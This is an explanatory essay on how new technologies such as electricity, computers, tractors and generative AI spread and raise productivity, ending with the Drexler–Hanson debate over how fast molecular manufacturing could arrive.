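In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in American output per hour fell from 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 per cent between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists called this combination of widespread computers and slow productivity growth the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox.

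David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electricity as a precedent for computers. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. Less than 5 per cent of factory drive was electric in 1899, and the share took another two decades to reach about half. According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, but even a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. David therefore expected a long transition, with disappointing figures, before computers raised productivity. In a longer version of the argument, David (1989) warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally, so his prediction concerned the sequence of events more than their dates.

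At first he seemed to be right. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the early 1990s, then about a percentage point faster from 1995 until about 2004. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reproduce estimates of what contributed to the faster growth.

| Source of growth, 1995–2004 | Percentage points a year |
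|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.78 |
| More of other capital per hour worked | 0.44 |
| Higher productivity in making information technology | 0.72 |
| Higher productivity in the rest of the economy | 0.90 |

Information technology accounts directly for 1.50 of these 2.84 points, which is strong evidence that computers mattered but weaker evidence for David's explanation. Almost half of the 1.50 points came from firms that made computers, chips and similar goods, whose progress did not depend on customers reorganising their work. Any gains from reorganisation would be included in the last row, along with every other improvement in the economy.

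The end of the boom fits the precedent less well. After about 2004, growth in output per hour fell back to roughly its pace before the boom. Productivity growth in American manufacturing also slowed after the 1920s, but it remained far above its rate in the 1910s. Bakker and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity across the private economy grew by 1.87 per cent a year in 1929–41, 2.00 per cent in 1948–60 and 2.23 per cent in 1960–73. Someone using electricity as a guide would therefore have expected the late 1990s to begin a long period of fast growth. In their 2003 essay, David and Wright did see signs of a coming phase of faster productivity growth from information technology, but growth slowed instead. David was right that computers would eventually raise measured productivity growth, but the rise lasted only nine years, and the history of electricity gave no reason to expect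 it to end so soon.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary changes take money and time, and statisticians record some of these inputs but not what they produce. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that a new technology may therefore seem to hurt productivity at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the accounting and named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

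When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it in national output and then in the capital stock. When the firm pays its own staff to redesign procedures or retrain colleagues, it usually creates something just as durable, but statisticians mostly record the wages as a running cost. While the firm is investing, its recorded output is too low because it omits the redesign. Later its recorded capital is too low, so statisticians credit the returns on the redesign to productivity.

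Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth 1 a year. For three years, it assigns ten of them to redesigning the work. Each year's redesign is worth 10 and adds 2 to the annual output of goods from the next year on.

| Year | Goods (recorded) | Redesign (unrecorded) | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 102 |
| 3 | 94 | 10 | 104 |
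| 4 onwards | 106 | 0 | 106 |

Recorded output per worker falls by 10 per cent in the first year and jumps by almost 13 per cent in the fourth. Total output per worker, including the redesign, never falls and never rises by more than 2 per cent in a year, so the national accounts exaggerate both the slump and the surge. The extra 6 a year is a 20 per cent return on redesign worth 30. If statisticians counted the redesign as capital and subtracted its return, total factor productivity would be the same in every year. The firm still makes 24 fewer goods in the first three years than it would have without the redesign, and needs four more years to make up the loss.

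In general, if the recorded inputs stay the same and the unrecorded amounts are small,

error in measured productivity growth ≈ (s_U × g_U) − (s_I × g_I),

where s_U is the share of income that comes from unrecorded capital, g_U is the growth rate of that capital, s_I is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and g_I is the growth rate of that investment. Early on, investment grows quickly while the capital still earns little, so the error is negative. It becomes positive when investment levels off and the capital it has built up goes on growing.

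The J-curve fits electrification only in part, because factory buildings and motors are recorded as capital. The unrecorded part would be new layouts, procedures and training. Productivity growth of 0.2 per cent a year in 1909–19 looks like the bottom of a J, but those years also include the First World War. Economists cannot directly observe the unrecorded investment that accompanies computers, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from the stock market, where investors may value a firm at much more than its recorded assets. The extra value could reflect redesigned work, but it could also reflect market power or excessive optimism among investors.

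### Other causes of the 1920s surge

Rising wages are the main rival explanation for the surge. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the United States. The war and then new laws stopped mass immigration, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly pay, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. This gave employers good reason to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and use their time better. David and Wright emphasise this change too, and think that it and electrification reinforced each other.

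A rough comparison with Britain suggests that higher wages were not enough by themselves to produce productivity growth like America's. Between 1913 and 1924, manufacturing wages rose about as fast relative to wholesale prices in Britain as in America, but British productivity responded much less. It grew by 1.9 per cent a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6 per cent before the war. Britain also got cheap grid electricity later. It built most of its national grid in 1929–33, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the late 1920s. This timing supports electricity as a cause, although British exporters were also struggling with lost markets and an overvalued pound in the 1920s.

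Henry Ford's assembly line spread in the same decade, and economists can count it either as a separate invention or as an effect of electricity. David and Wright treat it as part of electrification, partly because wires suited the assembly line's layout better than shafts did. But Ford's Highland Park plant used group drive as well as unit drive, so an assembly line did not require a motor on every machine. The share of the surge credited to electricity depends partly on how economists classify inventions like this one.

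To put a figure on that share, Bakker and colleagues repeated a calculation that David had made in 1991. They compared manufacturing industries to see whether productivity accelerated more in those that added more electric motors per unit of labour. For each extra percentage point of annual growth in motor power, productivity growth rose by about 0.203 points. Motor power grew by 6.19 per cent a year in the 1920s, so its contribution was

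6.19 × 0.203 ≈ 1.26 percentage points a year,

or about a third of the acceleration. David had found nearly half. Adding the progress of firms that made electrical machinery, Bakker and colleagues attribute 28 per cent of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electricity.

Economic historians also disagree about why so many industries improved at once. The economist Arnold Harberger compared growth that rises evenly across industries to yeast, and growth that springs up here and there to mushrooms. David and Wright found that productivity accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, a yeast-like pattern that they attributed partly to electricity. Bakker and colleagues agree that the growth was widespread, but they conclude that many separate improvements happened to coincide, because electricity's contribution varied more from industry to industry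 than the rest of the growth did.

Both estimates are uncertain because they rely on differences between industries. If electricity helped every industry equally, this method would miss the gain. But an industry that was prospering for some other reason would probably have built new factories and filled them with motors, and the method would then overstate the motors' effect. A third is a reasonable central figure, and it's still a large effect. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, so 1.26 points there would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth, not far below steam's peak contribution in Britain.

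In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) question whether the benefits were delayed at all. They suspected that early electricity wasn't worth its price for most factories, and tested this with American census data from 1890 to 1940. Hydroelectric stations produced the cheapest power, but at first it could not travel far. They therefore compared energy-intensive industries with industries that used little energy, and checked whether the productivity gap between them grew more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric station than in counties farther away. This comparison removes any advantage that a county gave to all its industries, or that an industry had everywhere.

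Gains in output per worker appeared near the stations by 1900. By 1920, productivity there had grown about 10 per cent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity than in one at the 25th, beyond any such gap in other counties. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries were also using more capital and employing people in a wider variety of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues found the familiar long lag when they compared industries nationally and ignored location.

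Factory owners with cheap power could evidently reorganise within about a decade, so much of the national delay was a wait for cheap power to reach most factories. Old plant mattered most to owners who would still have saved little by switching. The study is less informative about the 1920s surge because it measures differences between places and industries, not the national total. It is still the best evidence against treating four decades as the time people need to learn to use a new technology.

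### Telling a delayed effect from a small one

Anyone who believes in a technology can explain its absence from the productivity figures by saying that the complementary changes are incomplete. This explanation seems correct if the figures improve, but it can also survive if they don't, since the changes may just need more time. The J-curve makes it easier still to defend, because even a fall in productivity can count as a sign of investment. David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, treats three competing explanations of the computer paradox as compatible, since a single transition is likely to produce all the effects they describe. This may be right, but a theory that expects all these effects is harder to refute.

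As with steam, the early gains from electricity are hard to detect in national productivity figures. If fully reorganised factories produce 25 per cent more from the same inputs, but account for only 4 per cent of the economy's inputs, national output is just 1 per cent higher, which is easy to miss among recessions and measurement errors. Once they account for 60 per cent of inputs, national output is 15 per cent higher.

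Users who have already made the changes provide better evidence. If the effect is large but delayed, they should be clearly more productive than similar users who bought the technology but changed nothing else. If the effect is small, even they will have gained little. The comparison needs care because well-managed firms are likely to reorganise first and would have done better anyway. Fiszbein and colleagues reduced this problem by using distance from hydropower, which was much less related to how well a factory was managed.

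Someone who claims that an effect is delayed should also be able to list the missing changes and measure their progress. For electricity these were cheap purchased power, machine tools with their own motors, and new buildings, all of which an observer could have tracked in 1910. The forecaster can then calculate how much national output should have risen at each stage. If reorganised factories had accounted for 60 per cent of the economy's inputs but had raised national output by only 1 or 2 per cent, the promised 25 per cent gain would have been wrong, and further delay could not have explained the shortfall.

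## Whether new technologies now spread faster

A forecaster who expects a new technology to take as long to spread as steam or electricity assumes that the pace of diffusion stays the same from one technology to the next. Economists have tested this assumption with records from most of the world's countries. New technologies now reach countries sooner after their invention than they once did, but there is much weaker evidence that people then start using them heavily any sooner.

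### Two centuries of adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The technologies include steam and motor ships, railways, cars, aircraft, the telegraph, electricity, a type of steel furnace, personal computers, the internet and MRI scanners.

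For most technologies and countries, nobody recorded the date of first use. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred it from how each technology grew later. In their model, a technology grows very fast just after it arrives, because each new version adds a lot to a small range, and then growth slows. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country probably started recently. If it has settled down, the country probably started long ago. They fitted this equation:

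m = a + y + bt + c × [0.3 × ln(t − T) − 0.7 × (y − l)]

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, y is the logarithm of national output, y − l is the logarithm of output per head, and T is the year of adoption. The ln(t − T) term produces the curve. Its slope, 1/(t − T), falls from 0.2 five years after adoption to 0.02 after fifty years. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the values of a and T that best fitted each of the other countries. The lag is T minus the year of invention.

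For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives adoption years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Measured from 1788, when an American inventor patented a steamboat, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. These dates come from fitted curves and don't show when the first steamship entered service. Japan's curve fits badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn also had to discard nearly a third of their estimates because they put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

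The remaining 836 estimated lags have a mean of 47 years and a median of 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before computers or post-war globalisation. The published version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2010), puts the mean lag at 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper that extends the method to 31 technologies, puts it at 41 years and also finds a decline in lags.

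Gaps in the data bias the trend in both directions. The data end in 2003, so the longest lag they could show for the internet, which Comin and Hobijn date from 1983, is 20 years, while a steamship lag could be more than 200. Countries that adopted recent inventions after 2003 are therefore missing, which makes those inventions seem to have spread faster than they did. But poor countries, which probably adopted older technologies last, often have no usable data on them, so the lags for those technologies look too short as well. The 2003 cut-off matters much less for inventions made before 1950, and their lags fell at almost the same rate. The decline is therefore probably real, but 4.3 years per decade is a rough estimate.

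### Arriving early but being used little

A country can get a new technology quickly and still use very little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures adoption lags separately from intensity of use, which is how much of a technology a country uses once it has it. Another version of the paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), explains that a technology's growth follows a similar curve in every country, with later arrival shifting the curve to the right and lower use shifting it down.

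Suppose one country has 100 telephones per thousand people ten years after they arrive and 400 after thirty years. Another country gets telephones five years later and uses them half as intensively, so it has 50 per thousand people ten years after they arrive there and 200 after thirty. If the second country had gotten telephones five years sooner, it would have had no delay, but it would still have had half as many per person at each stage.

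Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. They conclude that differences in lags explain a significant part of the growth in the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and that differences in intensity explain its growth in the twentieth. The World Intellectual Property Organization estimates that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones.

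*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4 per cent a year, which would close half of a gap in 17 years, and that convergence has been three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. These findings are compatible with Comin and Mestieri's, despite the apparent contradiction, because *Five Facts* follows the gap in one technology as it ages, while Comin and Mestieri compare newer technologies with older ones. A gap can shrink steadily and still be wider than the gap in an older technology was at the same age. *Five Facts* also finds that the logistic curve no longer fits once intensity of use is counted as well as adoption. A household that already has a telephone can buy another or make more calls.

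Generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or computer code on request, already shows a similar difference between arrival and use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared use of Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, in more than 150 countries by dividing each country's share of Claude's use by its share of the working-age population. The result was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. These figures cover only one company's product, and people in some countries may prefer a competitor. Even so, Claude was available in all four countries within a few years of its release, and the differences in use were very large.

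### Why farmers kept their horses

Economists often blame slow adoption on frictions, obstacles that stop people from buying a machine that would already pay for itself. Examples include poor information, lack of credit and the trouble of learning a new method. Many economists thought the farm tractor was a clear case. American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and tractors spread quickly only after 1940, although their prices had been about as low in the 1920s. The economist Sally Clarke estimated that for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

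Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether farmers had good reason to wait before adopting tractors. They built a model without frictions, in which farmers rented machines, animals and land each year and chose the most profitable mix. They used actual prices, wages and interest rates for 1910–60, and estimated tractor quality from the features and prices of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. Their model closely reproduced the spread of tractors, including the slow start.

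Better tractors and higher wages explain most of the timing of farmers' switch from horses to tractors. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price, adjusted for inflation, rose only modestly. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. Wages mattered because working with horses took more labour than working with tractors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tractor costs $150 a year more than a team of horses but saves 600 hours of work. At 20 cents an hour, it saves $120 in wages, so the farmer should keep the horses. At 40 cents, it saves $240, so the farmer should switch even if the tractor is no better than before.

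Manuelli and Seshadri also ran the model with each of these changes removed. It predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s when wages were fixed at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade when tractor quality was fixed at its 1910 level. Fixing the price of horses made hardly any difference, because buying the horses was a small part of the cost of farming with them.

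Some of this close fit was built in, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose parameters that made the model match the data for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that its farm output matched the actual figure every year. A better test is how well the model predicts data they did not fit. It did reasonably well on farm employment and land prices, where its predictions had correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 with the actual figures. The model takes the slow improvement of tractors as given, so frictions may still have held back the manufacturers.

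Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, adds that early tractors suited only some crops and field operations. They spread rapidly in those uses and reached the others only after manufacturers developed more versatile models. The national count of tractors, like that of steam engines, therefore combines uses where adoption began early with uses where it began late.

If buyers mostly wait until a machine is worth its price, shorter adoption lags may mean only that later inventions became good value sooner, not that people have become quicker to accept new things. Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that nuclear power spread in the same way. It supplied less than 4 per cent of American electricity in 1971 and about 20 per cent by 1990, after the oil shocks had made competing energy sources more expensive, and construction stopped once oil was cheap again. They acknowledge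 that nobody knows how far the findings about tractors apply to other technologies.

### Generative AI and earlier technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang compare generative AI with earlier technologies by counting from the year of each one's first usable product: 1896 for electricity, 1977 for the personal computer, 1995 for the internet and 2019 for generative AI. Their figures for AI come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 33 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024 and 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

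Computer use at work grew more slowly, from 25 per cent of employed adults in 1984 to 37 per cent in 1989, 46 per cent in 1993 and 56 per cent in 2003. Internet use at work rose from 16 per cent in 1997 to 26 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2001, and was still 42 per cent in 2003. If years are counted as Esposito and Zhang count them, AI took about as long as the internet to reach a little under half of workers, and less than half as long as the computer. Electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power after eight years, though this share of horsepower cannot be compared directly with shares of workers.

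Between 39 and 45 per cent of adults under 65 used generative AI at home five to six years after 2019. The internet reached a similar share of households after five years, computers after 22 and electricity after 26. These comparisons are imperfect because surveys counted people for AI but households for the older technologies. A household counts even if only one member uses the technology, so AI would look faster if surveys counted it the same way. But buying a family computer in the 1980s was a much bigger commitment than trying a free chatbot.

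The ranking also depends on the starting year. The table shows how long each technology took to reach a little under half of workers, with the starting year in brackets. The 1983 starting year for the internet comes from Comin and Hobijn, and the others come from Esposito and Zhang.

| Technology and share of workers | Years from early breakthrough | Years from first usable product | Years from mass-market standard |
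|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 46% in 1993 | 22 (1971) | 16 (1977) | 12 (1981) |
| Internet, 42% in 2001 | 18 (1983) | 6 (1995) | – |
| Generative AI, 45% in 2026 | 13.5 (2012) | 7 (2019) | 3.5 (2022) |

Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer from every starting point, but its lead grows from 1.6 times as fast to 3.4 times as fast as the starting point gets later. It spread more than four years faster than the internet in the first column and slightly slower in the second. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Singapore and Hong Kong adopted the internet seven years after 1983. That puts adoption in 1990, five years before Esposito and Zhang start counting.

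In Anthropic's report, Appel and colleagues call AI's adoption speed "unprecedented". They date the personal computer from 1981 and AI, evidently, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and find that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Esposito and Zhang, who date AI from 2019, call its adoption at work fast but not without precedent.

A 2019 start probably makes AI look too slow. Their choice for that year, GPT-2, was of little use to ordinary office workers, whereas anyone with enough money could buy a personal computer in 1977 and put it to work. ChatGPT's release is more like that of the IBM PC in 1981, and Esposito and Zhang pair the two. By that comparison, AI took 3.5 years and the computer 12. This difference doesn't show that AI itself spreads three times as easily, because ChatGPT's users already had computers, phones and internet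 connections, while the computer's early users had to buy the machine.

### What the adoption figures count

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms, not workers, about AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of businesses with employees said they used AI to produce goods or services. By October 2025 the share was 10 per cent. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to 17 per cent. It had reached 24 per cent by October 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang.

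The share of firms using AI grew by a factor of about 3.8 in three years, combining growth of 2.7 times in the 25 months under the old question with 1.4 times in the 11 months under the new one. This estimate assumes that both measures would have grown at the same rate if the Bureau had asked both questions throughout. Comparing the first figure directly with the last gives more than sixfold growth, but much of that came from the change of question.

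The share of firms using AI is lower than the share of workers who do, partly because a shop with three employees counts as much as a company with thirty thousand. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge. Neither figure shows how much work people do with AI, since a simple question about use may not distinguish people who use it every week from those who rely on it for most of the working day.

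The share of work hours is a better measure of intensity:

share of hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours in which they use it.

If 45 per cent of workers each use AI for 5 per cent of their hours, AI is used in 2.25 per cent of all working hours (assuming that users and non-users work equally long). If the same workers used it for 20 per cent of their hours, that share would quadruple to 9 per cent, but a survey that counts users would show no change.

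Anthropic's data give some evidence about how people use AI, though not about hours. Appel and colleagues found that users handed over a complete task in 27 per cent of Claude conversations in late 2024 and in 39 per cent in August 2025. Claude may have improved, people may have learned to trust it, or the mix of users may have changed. The increase doesn't show whether anyone had reorganised work around those tasks, as factory owners did when they replaced shafts with separate motors. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will need costly changes to their data and organisation before they can use AI for complex tasks. A firm could therefore answer yes to the Census question years before it makes the changes that matter most for its productivity.

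### How far the trend can be extrapolated

Comin and Hobijn warn that the fall in adoption lags "cannot go on forever". Their upper estimate is that the internet, dated from 1983, took 15 years to reach half of the countries. If lags kept falling from there by 4.3 years per decade, a technology invented in 2018 would have no lag, and later ones would have negative lags, which is impossible.

If the lag between a technology's invention and its spread to half of the world's countries shrinks by a constant proportion, it never reaches zero. Railways, dated from 1825, had a lag of about 100 years. The lag fell to 15 years over the next 158 years of inventions, so it halved about every 58 years. On that trend, a technology invented in 2019 would have a lag of about ten years, whereas the straight line predicts about zero. Both trends fit the same long decline, so a forecaster can reasonably expect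 a short lag but cannot say how short.

Within an industry, the date of invention is a weaker guide to how fast a technology spreads. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual users. Steam locomotives took 54 years and diesel locomotives 25, which fits the idea that newer technologies spread faster. But hybrid corn, which American farmers began planting in the 1930s, took only 4 to 12 years depending on the region, while a steel furnace invented in 1950 took more than 20. Farmers could buy new seed every spring, but a steelmaker had to replace an expensive plant.

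The arrival trend is also a poor guide to what happens after a technology reaches a country, since the gap between countries in intensity of use widened even while their adoption lags converged. Fast early growth does not show where use will level off, either. The share of American workers using the internet at work rose by 16 percentage points between 2000 and 2001 and then did not rise in the next two years. A forecaster who extended the first year's growth would have predicted that every American worker would be online by 2005.

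## Drexler's comparison of molecular manufacturing with the growth of industry

An adoption lag begins with a technology's invention, so past lags cannot show when a future technology will be invented. Forecasters have to estimate that date as well. The engineer Eric Drexler has faced this problem since the 1980s, when he began writing about molecular manufacturing, in which machinery would build products by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. He later renamed it atomically precise manufacturing. He compares its machinery with a factory, its development with the way people use tools to make better tools, and its likely effect with the industrial revolution.

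Although Drexler compares molecular manufacturing with the growth of industry, he argues that once the machinery exists, the change could be much faster than the one steam brought. He usually avoids giving a date for the machinery itself.

### How molecular manufacturing would work

The clearest short account of molecular manufacturing is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), a charitable funder's interview notes. It describes a "nanofactory", the size of a desktop machine or larger, that would take in small, cheap molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, huge numbers of tiny devices would bring the molecules together in a planned order and at planned places, where they would react to form parts. Larger devices would join these parts into bigger ones until the product was complete. A data file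 would specify the product, as it does for a 3D printer.

Chemists already make complicated molecules, mostly in liquids, where molecules collide at random. They control the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions. A nanofactory would control which molecules met, and where, allowing reactions that random collisions cannot produce reliably. It could make flawless pieces of very strong materials such as diamond. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler estimated that diamond-based materials would be about fifty times as strong, for their weight, as the aluminium in the space shuttle.

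The machinery would be fast because its parts would have very little distance to travel. If molecules sit one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart on a conveyor that moves at 10 centimetres a second, the number that pass a given point each second is

0.1 ÷ 0.000000001 = 100 million.

Drexler cut this figure to 1 million to be cautious, and still calculated that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. In a letter at the front of *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler wrote that raw materials would probably be the main cost of production, at about a dollar a kilogram.

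In 1986 Drexler imagined microscopic "assemblers" that could copy themselves. He replaced them with desktop-sized factories in *Nanosystems* (1992), because he had concluded that tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complicated. *Nanosystems* is a technical book, with a stricter standard of proof and a narrower range of materials and products than the earlier one. Critics' objections to the assembler may not apply to the factory. Most people now use "nanotechnology" to mean coatings, fine particles, small transistors and much else, rather than either of Drexler's designs.

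### What Drexler compares with factories

Drexler's most literal comparison is between machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his 1986 description of an assembler with conveyor belts that carry parts from one machine to the next. In *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book that Drexler co-wrote, readers picture an automated factory and then imagine it a million times smaller and a million times faster. This helps explain how quickly the machinery would work, but it has no bearing on how soon anyone could build it.

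The comparison with toolmaking is more relevant to timing. By Drexler's account, he wrote *Engines of Creation* to estimate what people could eventually make with manufacturing systems that were themselves the product of earlier systems, in a chain starting from those available at the time. Boring machines and the steam engines they made possible formed a short chain of this kind. In the interview notes Drexler describes the chain that he has in mind for molecular manufacturing:

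- Researchers build a kind of 3D printer from biological molecules that assemble themselves in liquid. Light signals control its position to about a nanometre. It is too floppy to place individual small molecules, but it can choose where larger building blocks attach.
- They use it to make stiffer devices that still work in liquid. Machinery sets each molecule's position, while random motion turns it until it fits.
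- They gradually remove the liquid, and machinery takes over all the movement, which makes it possible to work with hard materials in a dry factory.

Drexler advises developers to keep the liquid for as long as they can, because it carries and turns molecules without machinery. He also says that the early devices are hard to design but fairly easy to make with existing methods, while the late ones are simple to design but nobody can make them yet.

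This chain gives the order of the steps but not their number or length. Suppose molecular manufacturing needs ten generations of tools and the first takes five years. If every generation takes as long as the first, the chain takes 50 years. If better tools speed up the work so that each generation takes a fifth less time than the one before, it takes about 22 years. If each takes half as long as the one before, it takes about 10. Drexler expects some acceleration of this kind. But calculations about finished machinery cannot show which case is right, because the time depends on how often experiments fail and how many people are working on them.

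Drexler also compares molecular manufacturing with spaceflight. In *Engines of Creation* he wrote that the principles of rocketry were clear by the 1930s and that engineers knew many of the details by the early 1950s, so they could plan a trip to the Moon. He used the same example in a 2013 article for the Oxford Martin School, noting that decades of steady progress followed the first analyses. The comparison supports his claim that people can use sound physics to foresee a technology well before anyone builds it, but it also suggests that the wait can be long.

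Drexler explicitly compares the speeds of these changes in *Radical Abundance* (2013), in a passage quoted by Hanson (2013) in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He writes that farming took millennia to spread, industry took centuries to rise, and the internet's cables and other equipment took decades. Change in an era of molecular manufacturing, he says, might take less time than any of these, and if nothing restrained it, it "could unfold at the speed of new digital media". He therefore uses the industrial revolution to show how large the change would be, but rejects it as a guide to the pace.

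Drexler argues that a nanofactory could switch to a new product without a new plant or a long period of production engineering, and that customers with their own nanofactories could download a design instead of waiting for a delivery. If the new product was also cheaper and clearly better, the old one would quickly lose its market. In effect, he denies that whatever slowed earlier technologies will slow molecular manufacturing. American factory owners waited for cheap power, new machine tools and new buildings, but he argues that a nanofactory would provide its own equivalents.

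Drexler's argument is good for the causes he names, but it leaves out others. An airline could not put passengers in a much lighter aircraft as soon as the design was downloaded, because regulators would want it tested first. Builders, doctors and armies would also have to learn what the new products could do. Diffusion could therefore be slow for bridges even if it was quick for laptops.

Drexler was more cautious about development in the same year, writing in his Oxford Martin article that the path "will not be short" and that revolutionary results "will not come quickly". The two positions are consistent if reaching the first capable machinery is slow and progress afterwards is fast. In 2006 he had described a threshold past which developments in the molecular world would "burst forth" and transform technology on a human scale. Peter (2013), reviewing *Radical Abundance* on the Bayesian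 Investor blog, found it more cautious than Drexler's earlier books.

### The exchange with Robin Hanson

Hanson, who called Drexler one of his heroes, accepted that physical law allows molecular manufacturing, and that it would eventually shorten supply chains, speed up retooling and bring the cost of most goods close to the cost of their energy, cooling and raw materials. But he objected that none of this shows how fast people will develop it. Drexler's physics, he wrote, is equally consistent with technology improving at its present rate for a few more centuries or ten times more slowly for millennia.

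Hanson himself guessed that the world had come about 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full molecular manufacturing in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*. He saw no acceleration, so he estimated that one to three centuries remained. He invited experts to give better figures.

Hanson also complained that Drexler's discussion of society depended on a sudden arrival of molecular manufacturing. Drexler worried, for example, that a country with a lead of a few years might gain an enormous military advantage, which makes sense only if a few years' lead means a great difference in ability. Hanson found no argument for this except that finished nanofactories would work quickly. He pointed out that modern jets can circle the world quickly, but the first nation to industrialise could not use them to conquer it, because jets came only after a long period of development in which its rivals also advanced.

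Drexler replied about three weeks later, objecting first to the evidence behind Hanson's guess. Most research funded as "nanotechnology" was materials science, he wrote, and the US programmes had deliberately turned away from molecular manufacturing. He compared extrapolating from their progress to predicting passenger aircraft from progress in catapults. He thought the relevant evidence was in chemistry and molecular biology, where the largest three-dimensional structures researchers could build with atomic precision had grown since 1986 from hundreds of atoms to many millions. In his view, the barriers to using these abilities were mostly conceptual and institutional.

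Drexler also denied having predicted that molecular manufacturing would come soon. He wrote that he was careful to describe what was possible and to keep engineering analysis separate from speculation about what people would do. One possibility he described was rapid progress after a certain technical threshold, and he had explained the technical basis for this in the book and an appendix.

(They also argued about whether Drexler believed that abundance would leave people satisfied. He answered that he had been writing about the vital interests of nations, not personal desires. Hanson accepted the correction but doubted that countries would stop caring about resources while their citizens still wanted more.)

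Hanson conceded that Drexler had not argued strongly that molecular manufacturing would arrive soon. He still objected to the claim that the change would be sudden, because the book's account of the social effects relied on it, and showing that an event is possible does not show that it is likely. He took Drexler's main argument to be that designs could travel as fast as digital files, and he tested it against industries where they already do. Anyone can copy a novel, a song or a program almost instantly and at almost no cost. If easy copying were enough for rapid improvement, all three should be improving very fast. Hanson saw no such gains in novels or music, and he credited most of the gains in software to better hardware.

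Drexler answered with passages from the book. Manufacturers could gain a great deal just by replacing the structural parts of existing products with lighter, stronger and cheaper ones. A business that could supply vehicles with half the mass, or electronics with ten thousand times the capacity, would quickly displace its competitors. Product cycles would also shorten once firms no longer had to wait for prototypes, production engineering and new plants.

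Hanson agreed that this would happen if a mature technology "were to drop out of the sky". But he asked Drexler to imagine it arriving gradually, with production lines slowly becoming cheaper and more reliable, accepting a few more chemicals as ingredients, and forming a few more kinds of bond, while people automated one step after another. The products would then improve no faster than the production lines, he argued. He added that novels, music and software no longer faced the delays Drexler listed, yet had not improved much faster than before. Software had already been improving quickly when it still shipped on disks.

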